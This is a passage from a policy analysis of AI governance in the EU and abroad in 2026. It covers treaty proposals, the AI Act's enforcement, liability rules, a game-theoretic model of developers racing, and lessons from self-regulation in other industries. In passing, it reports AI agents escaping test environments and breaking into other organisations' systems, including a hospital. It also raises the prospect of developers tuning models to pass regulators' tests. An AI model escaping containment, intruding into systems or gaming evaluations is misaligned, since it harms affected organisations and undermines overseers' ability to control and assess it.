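Parliament had asked for something firmer the day before the Dublin meeting. About two thirds of the members who took part in the vote backed the non-binding resolution calling for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Parliament cannot open treaty negotiations itself. The Council has to authorise them, normally on the Commission's recommendation, and most major agreements need Parliament's consent once they have been negotiated.

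Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has suggested an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors check these declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. If material is missing, the agency can report the state to the UN Security Council.

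The method works because nuclear material is physical and scarce. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power that a large training run needs. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip would do:

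0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore occupy about 32,000 such chips for three months. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size from its electricity use and chip purchases. They would have more trouble telling what the chips were doing, since the same machines can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can also be copied, and its weights fit on a few storage drives.

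The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with an understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union, the two states with the largest arsenals. A European initiative on AI would need the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Even then, a treaty can lose members. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

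The civil-society groups AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society want governments to start by limiting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. They called for this in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September. The limit addresses the danger von der Leyen had described a week earlier. Inspectors would find it harder to check than the size of a training run, because developers already use AI to write much of their ordinary code, and someone would have to define which uses are permitted.

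### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission signed it for the EU on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, as did the United States and the UK. Signing alone does not make a state a party to the convention, which takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

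The convention binds states, which must act through their own laws. They must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the lifecycle of AI systems, and give people a way to complain about serious violations. They must also adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including testing before first use where appropriate. Each party must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

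States have considerable freedom in how they do this. They must apply the convention's principles to public authorities, but for private companies they may choose "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The parties report to each other at a conference, which cannot fine states or laboratories.

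The convention's wording fits the summer's incidents better than the AI Act's in one respect. Both exempt research on systems that are not yet available for use, but the convention's exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that breaks out of a test and disables a hospital's computers could plausibly meet that condition. The convention will probably still have little effect inside the EU, because the EU planned to implement it through the AI Act and other existing laws. Companies would have no new duties until the EU or a member state wrote them into law.

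### The dispute over liability

Courts can also make developers more careful by ordering them to pay for the harm they cause. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive for this purpose in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. In October 2026, members of Parliament wanted to revive the directive, Soares reported.

The draft would have made it easier to win a claim based on a developer's fault. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to hand over evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if the provider refused. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

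To win damages, the payment company in Milan that the imaginary Kestrel 2 disrupts has to link a careless decision in a laboratory to the behaviour of an agent whose records only the developer holds. The draft's presumption could have helped if the court found that link excessively difficult to prove. The company would still have had to establish fault, which would have raised again the dispute over whether the AI Act covered the unreleased model.

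The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It is easier for some victims to use because they do not have to prove fault. But it compensates only natural persons, so the payment company could not use it to recover its own losses. Businesses could have used the withdrawn directive. This is the strongest reason to revive it in response to the summer's incidents, several of which harmed companies.

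Liability offers limited protection against catastrophe. A developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance, and a court judgment years after an attack does not undo the harm. The Paris Call acknowledges this problem by promising to clarify liability for large-scale damage, but it does not choose a rule.

### American opposition and the last weeks of the year

Most of these proposals would affect American companies, and the US government opposed them. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies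 to assert centralised control over AI.

The United States cannot veto an EU law, but it can retaliate against one. In August 2025, President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The United States can also keep a treaty from covering most frontier developers by not joining it.

Some of the companies took a different position from their government. Altman told the Security Council in September that the world needed international standards for assessing AI capabilities and safety measures, Rai reports. In November Amodei published a second part of his essay, with principles for legislation. They included risk assessments, testing, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Such a law would let the laboratories avoid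 the competition problem of agreeing on a pace among themselves.

Carney called the absence of global AI governance an "enormous risk" on 18 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reports that he had discussed a possible framework with President Xi Jinping. At a minimum, he wanted countries to develop ways to monitor AI and share what they learned from incidents.

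At the end of the month Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to a committee of MPs. It would keep humans able to intervene in AI systems, require developers to disclose risks and report incidents, let independent experts assess the companies, and direct AI towards public benefit. The UK's AI Security Institute was to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, more than nine months after the EU's leaders are due to discuss AI again.

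## The arguments on effectiveness and speed

Governments rely on talks and pledges partly because these are quick to arrange, whereas the AI Act took years. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, warns that the debate has already moved on to autonomous agents and independent testing before release, and that the Act could become secondary to rules that others set.

### How long each tool took

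The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and the enforcement powers began a little over 63 months later, on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) announced the end of the grace period just afterwards. The Paris Call took less than five months, if counted from the contacts between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. ABC Color describes those contacts as the Call's forerunner.

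| Measure | Start | End | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 63 months | Duties backed by fines and orders |
| Code of Practice | First meeting, September 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | Just over 9 months | A voluntary way to meet those duties |
| Digital Omnibus | Proposal, November 2025 | Entry into force, July 2026 | 8 months | Changes to the Act |
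| Paris Call | G7 contacts, June 2026 | Signature, November 2026 | Under 5 months | A pledge without a timetable or sanctions |
| First information requests | Enforcement powers, 2 August 2026 | Commission's confirmation, 1 September 2026 | About 4 weeks | Questions backed by fines |

The comparison makes the Code look better than it should. The drafters could work quickly because the Act had already settled who had to comply and with what. Without the Act, the Code would have been another voluntary pledge.

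Delay matters because the models improve in the meantime. METR estimates the length of software task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute and others put the doubling time of this kind of measure at about four months in 2026. The duties for frontier models began a year before the fines, so at that rate:

12 months ÷ 4 months = 3 doublings, and 2³ = 8

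If the best model could do a two-hour task when the duties began, its successor could do a sixteen-hour task by the time the Commission could impose fines.

The estimate is very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean about seventeenfold growth in a year. At the 2019 to 2025 average, when doubling took about seven months, growth would be roughly threefold. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. And a model that can complete software tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times more dangerous.

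Once a law exists, however, the Commission can request information, issue guidelines without asking Parliament, start a revision of the Code and designate a single dangerous model, all within weeks or months. Changing the compute threshold takes longer, since Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object. The EU has more flexibility than California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a clause that legislators dropped from California's Senate Bill 53. Under that clause, if a smaller developer had turned out to be dangerous, the state's attorney general would have had to report this to the legislature and wait for a new law.

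These quick tools work only within the Act's scope. Slaughter and May points out that a specialised model, such as one for biological research, could be very risky without being general-purpose. The rules on systemic risk would not apply to it, and the Commission could not change that with guidelines or a delegated act.

A binding measure can also be fast from the start if the government already has the legal power. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic took both offline for all users that day, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reported that the company said the security concern did not justify the order. An EU law takes years partly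 because companies, governments and members of Parliament can raise such objections before it applies.

### When talks are enough

Sam Altman told the G7 leaders in June that the world needed an "international forum" to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of the risks. A year earlier, Max Tegmark had argued in a column in Deccan Herald that the promises made at summits should become requirements. Either view can be right, depending on what each company would do if it expected its rivals to slow down.

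Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier sections, has one rival. Each company can slow down and finish its safety tests before release, or race and skip some of them. The table shows the developer's profit in millions of euros, after subtracting the expected cost of accidents. The numbers are illustrative, and the rival faces the same ones.

| Kestrel's developer | Rival slows down | Rival races |
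|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 500 | 100 |
| Races, if being first is worth little | 400 | 300 |
| Races, if being first is worth a lot | 700 | 300 |

If being first is worth little, the developer earns more by slowing down alongside its rival (500) than by racing ahead of it (400). It would race only for fear of being left behind with 100. Talks can reduce that fear. If the developer thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is the better choice when:

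500p + 100(1 − p) > 400p + 300(1 − p)

This simplifies to p > 2/3. A meeting might persuade the developer that the probability is that high, and independent evaluators working inside both companies could give it better reasons to believe it.

Restraint is harder to sustain with more companies. If the developer has eight rivals and each has an independent 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. That is just below two thirds, so the developer would race if a single defector could leave it behind. The absence of Google, Meta and xAI from the Paris Call is therefore a serious weakness if the aim is a common pace.

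Talks alone fail if being first is worth a lot. Suppose two developers each earn 500 if both slow down and 300 if both race. If only one races, it earns 700 and the other earns 100. Each earns 200 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 300 instead of 500. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each company profits from breaking the promise.

The example covers a single decision, but real companies deal with each other repeatedly. A company that breaks a promise this year may find that nobody trusts it next year, and that risk can be enough to make it keep its word. The risk is a weaker deterrent if companies cannot observe each other's breaches, or if one of them believes that the first to build a much more capable model will stay ahead permanently.

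Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to reality. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic says it would wait if all its rivals had good safeguards, as in the easier case. But companies have reasons to describe themselves that way, and they have kept easy promises more often than demanding ones. Some also ask for rules. Slaughter and May quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the release of models that fail safety tests "should be blocked or reversed", and suggests that intense rivalry could be a key reason developers want such rules. A company in the harder case would earn more if a law held everyone back.

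### What a penalty changes

A penalty can turn the harder case around. It deters a company from racing if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from racing

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act. If it sees a 50% chance that the Commission will discover the skipped tests and impose the full fine, the expected penalty is €300 million. After subtracting that penalty, the developer earns €400 million from racing if its rival slows down and nothing if its rival races. Slowing down earns it €500 million in the first case and €100 million in the second, so slowing down is now the better choice either way.

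The fine deters a violation only if the gain from it is below €300 million. If being first were worth €500 million more than slowing down, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83% for the fine to deter the violation.

A market restriction could cost the company more. If European customers pay the developer €5 billion a year and half of that is profit, six months off the EU market would cost it €1.25 billion. A 50% chance of that loss is an expected cost of €625 million, which is more than the €500 million gain. For a large developer, the power to restrict a model may therefore matter more than the fine. But a withdrawal would also hurt the European businesses that depend on the model, so the developer knows the Commission may hesitate to order one.

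These calculations, also illustrative, probably overstate the deterrent. The Commission may fine less than the maximum, and a court case can delay payment for years while the company benefits from its lead. A better chance of detection can partly offset this. Raising it from 25% to 50% doubles the expected penalty without any change in the law, which is a strong argument for spending on the AI Office's technical staff.

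The penalty also applies only to breaches. The Act allows a company to develop models as fast as it can if it does the required safety work. Fines can therefore discourage developers from skipping tests, but they do not enforce a slower pace.

### What regulators know

Officials have to understand the models to detect a breach, and critics argue that they depend on the companies for that understanding. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The American order of 12 June fell within that period, so not all of the delay was Anthropic's choice. At the G7 summit five days after the order, von der Leyen asked for shared access to American frontier models and called it a matter of "mutual interest".

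Voluntary cooperation has given the American authorities much earlier access to models. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. No statute required the agreements, but the government could also restrict the companies' exports, so goodwill may not fully explain their cooperation.

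The Commission's power to demand access matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. The Act leaves most testing to providers, so Slaughter and May thinks independent tests before release could have greater force. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio has also argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The critics are right that regulators depend on companies for information, but this dependence is partial, because the AI Office can check what one laboratory says against what its rivals and its own staff say.

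### Influence abroad

Supporters of EU regulation often claim that it also changes behaviour outside the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". A global company may follow EU rules everywhere because selling one version of its product is cheaper than selling several, and other governments may copy the rules.

Slaughter and May finds mixed evidence that the AI Act has had influence outside the EU. South Korea has passed a law with similar risk tiers and Brazil has proposed one, but the US federal government, the UK and China have chosen a lighter approach. The firm's best example of a company changing its conduct is Anthropic, which put hidden marks in its models' text worldwide and linked the decision to the Act. However, marking text does little to prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic may have had a technical reason for doing it worldwide, since running a separate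 model for each region takes a great deal of computing power.

CSIS compared nine frameworks on frontier safety, including six American state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments. All of them called for a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. Laura Caroli, who wrote the report, argues that this agreement arose because the frameworks evolved together, with the same few companies and experts working on many of them, and not because of a Brussels effect. Bengio, for example, supported a California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and soon afterwards began chairing a group that drafted the Code. President Biden's 2023 executive order was influential before the Act's rules on models were final.

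Caroli's account is more convincing than the idea that Brussels simply exported its rules, because it fits the order of events better. The EU rules could still affect conduct abroad less visibly, since a developer that tests a model for biological risk before releasing it in Europe also learns about the model it sells elsewhere.

### Models that companies withhold

Critics expect the opposite effect, that companies will keep their best products out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU.

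The data contain 68 delays and non-releases, and GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them to regulation. Data protection law was the main cause, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. That result is provisional, because the study covers only ten months of the Act's duties for general-purpose models and none of its enforcement. GovAI also had to infer companies' motives from public sources, and the study has not gone through formal peer review.

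The delays rarely affected the most capable model at the time. In one case, the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, while the model ranked highest on a widely used capability index. However, European developers could use it through a programming interface from the start. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK.

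Individual cases also point to other laws:

- In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of downloadable models that process both text and images. The licence excluded individuals and companies based in the EU, though they could still use products that others had built with the models. The AI Act's duties for such models did not begin until August.
- In 2026 Apple said it could not launch Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage* reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Apple planned to offer the assistant on Macs in the EU, where it saw no such obstacle.
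- In June 2026 Europeans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the American order, not EU law.

GovAI concludes that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. President Macron called the June order a "strictly nationalist" reaction but welcomed the American admission that frontier models could be dangerous. In December von der Leyen cited American and Chinese restrictions on advanced technology as a reason to invest where Europe's dependence was riskiest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

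Withholding a model from Europeans also has an unclear effect on their safety. They lose a tool they might have used to find flaws in their own software, but criminals elsewhere can still use it against them.

### The burden on European developers

European companies have complained that the rules hold them back against American rivals. Lufthansa, BNP Paribas and Mistral were among the companies that asked for a two-year delay in July 2025. The Decoder notes that the campaign was organised by General Catalyst, an American investment firm that has invested in Mistral. TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* reports that eight large groups, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens, called for streamlined AI rules in a joint article in May 2026.

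Their best argument is that some compliance costs are much the same for large and small companies. For illustration, if a safety team and its lawyers cost €10 million a year, that is 10% of turnover for a developer with €100 million and 0.05% for one with €20 billion. California limits the problem by applying its law only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, as CSIS explains. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk have no revenue threshold.

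However, these duties apply equally to American companies that sell in Europe, and most of the models above the threshold are theirs. CSIS cites data from May 2026 that list about eighteen models above 10²⁵ operations, the three largest from xAI and OpenAI. Most European signatories of the letter do not develop models of that size, and the EU has since postponed the rules on high-risk uses that would affect many of them.

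*Regulate or stagnate* (2025), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, concedes that too much regulation stifles innovation but argues that the real problem is the patchwork of different rules. Common rules would give every company the same clear conditions. This is a good argument for one EU law instead of 27 national ones, but it does not show that the EU's rules are as light as they could be or that they suit small developers.

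When the eight groups met European leaders in Paris in December 2026, they asked for large AI projects and better computing infrastructure, and they planned a privately funded centre for chip design. Removing every duty on systemic risk would not have provided the chips, so regulation is at most part of the reason European developers lag behind.

### Who gets a hearing

Talks with companies may give them too much influence over the rules. At the G7 summit in June, the hosts invited twelve technology executives, several of whom also met Macron privately. The Dublin summit had a more balanced set of speakers, including both Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton. But cash.ch's *Von der Leyen* reports that the leaders there mainly discussed how to keep up with the United States and China. Macron demanded at the summit that European technology firms get contracts for AI.

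This influence extends to legislation. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the final law. California's legislators added a similar requirement to Senate Bill 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois kept one, so companies do not always get these requirements removed.

Outsiders can compare two versions of a bill and see which clause has disappeared, but they cannot do this with a private conversation. Commissioners have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, but an entry with a name, a date and a subject does not show what anyone proposed. If von der Leyen meets the laboratories, detailed minutes and the presence of independent experts would make the meeting easier to judge. Companies might then be less frank, which is a drawback when officials need to learn about a recent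 accident.

### Scholars who reject the forecasts

Some scholars object to the assumptions behind the talks. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Abeba Birhane, who heads a research group on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, argue that the Commission relies too much on the views of American technology executives. In May 2025, von der Leyen had said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning as early as the following year. By the time the paper appeared, more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed a letter asking her to retract her statements about superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks.

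According to the letter, executives' claims are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". Shrishak and Birhane also criticise Karsten Wildberger, the German minister who has suggested an international agency for AI, for saying without evidence that machines surpass human intelligence. They worry less about safety rules than about what such claims encourage governments to buy and build. One of their examples is the EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

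The criticism is a good reason to be careful about sources. Amodei, for example, predicted a huge botnet within a year, but his company sells frontier models and may benefit if customers and governments consider them extremely powerful. Such warnings can also backfire. Uljan Sharka, the head of the European developer Domyn, said that Anthropic's claims about its models' ability to find software flaws had forced the American government to act.

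But a claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it, and the case for safety rules does not depend on superintelligence. In the summer after Shrishak and Birhane wrote, agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. A duty to contain models and to test them for known dangers is reasonable on that evidence alone. The case for pacing depends more on forecasts, because slowing down makes sense only if the next models are likely to pose dangers that safeguards can't handle. Officials in talks about pacing therefore need independent estimates as well as those of the people they have invited.

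### What other industries found

Research on other industries gives some idea of when voluntary promises work. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks or penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. A company with a poor record could join to help its reputation and change little.

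The EU has tried both a voluntary pledge and a binding law to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. In 1998 European carmakers promised to reduce the average for their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, but the average that year was about 154. In 2009 the EU adopted a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, with payments for every gram above it. The average fell below 130 in 2013. Part of this reduction appeared only in laboratory tests, however. The gap between emissions in official tests and in real driving grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation. A binding rule on AI could fail in the same way if developers optimised their models for the AI Office's tests.

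A pledge is more likely to work when companies expect a law if they fail. In 2000, while the Commission was considering legislation on PVC plastic, European manufacturers promised to stop using lead as a stabiliser by 2015, and they did. Importers had made no such promise, so the EU restricted lead in PVC by law in 2023. A pledge among the leading AI laboratories would have the same gap if a newcomer or a foreign competitor did not join.

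The American nuclear industry combined the two approaches most closely. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities set up an institute whose experts visit each plant and grade its safety. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of the institute's success to the companies' knowledge that an accident at one plant would damage them all. But the institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant changed its practices only after the federal regulator shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Evaluators working inside AI laboratories could similarly discover problems early, but they would need a regulator who could act if a company ignored their warnings.

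Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes a general strategy in which regulators start with persuasion and move to warnings, fines and finally a ban if a company does not cooperate. The AI Office's sequence of dialogue, information requests, evaluation and market restriction resembles this strategy. The approach works only if companies believe that the regulator will take the next step.

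Threats also have limits. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised to monitor their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to follow through if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a bad record were the least reliable. Regular inspection of all the leading laboratories may therefore do more to make them keep their promises than warning one of them after an accident.

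Turning pledges into law can also preserve their weaknesses. CSIS finds that the American bills that became law mostly mirrored existing industry practice, while stricter ones failed, and it describes the measures with the widest support as a minimum common denominator. The EU could use talks to go further, for example by asking the laboratories to agree on a containment test by a fixed date and announcing what it will do if they don't. The laboratories would have reason to believe this warning for models that the Act clearly covers, because the Commission could set out such a test in guidelines within months. For unreleased models whose coverage is in dispute, the Commission might have to threaten a new law, which Parliament and the Council would still have to pass.
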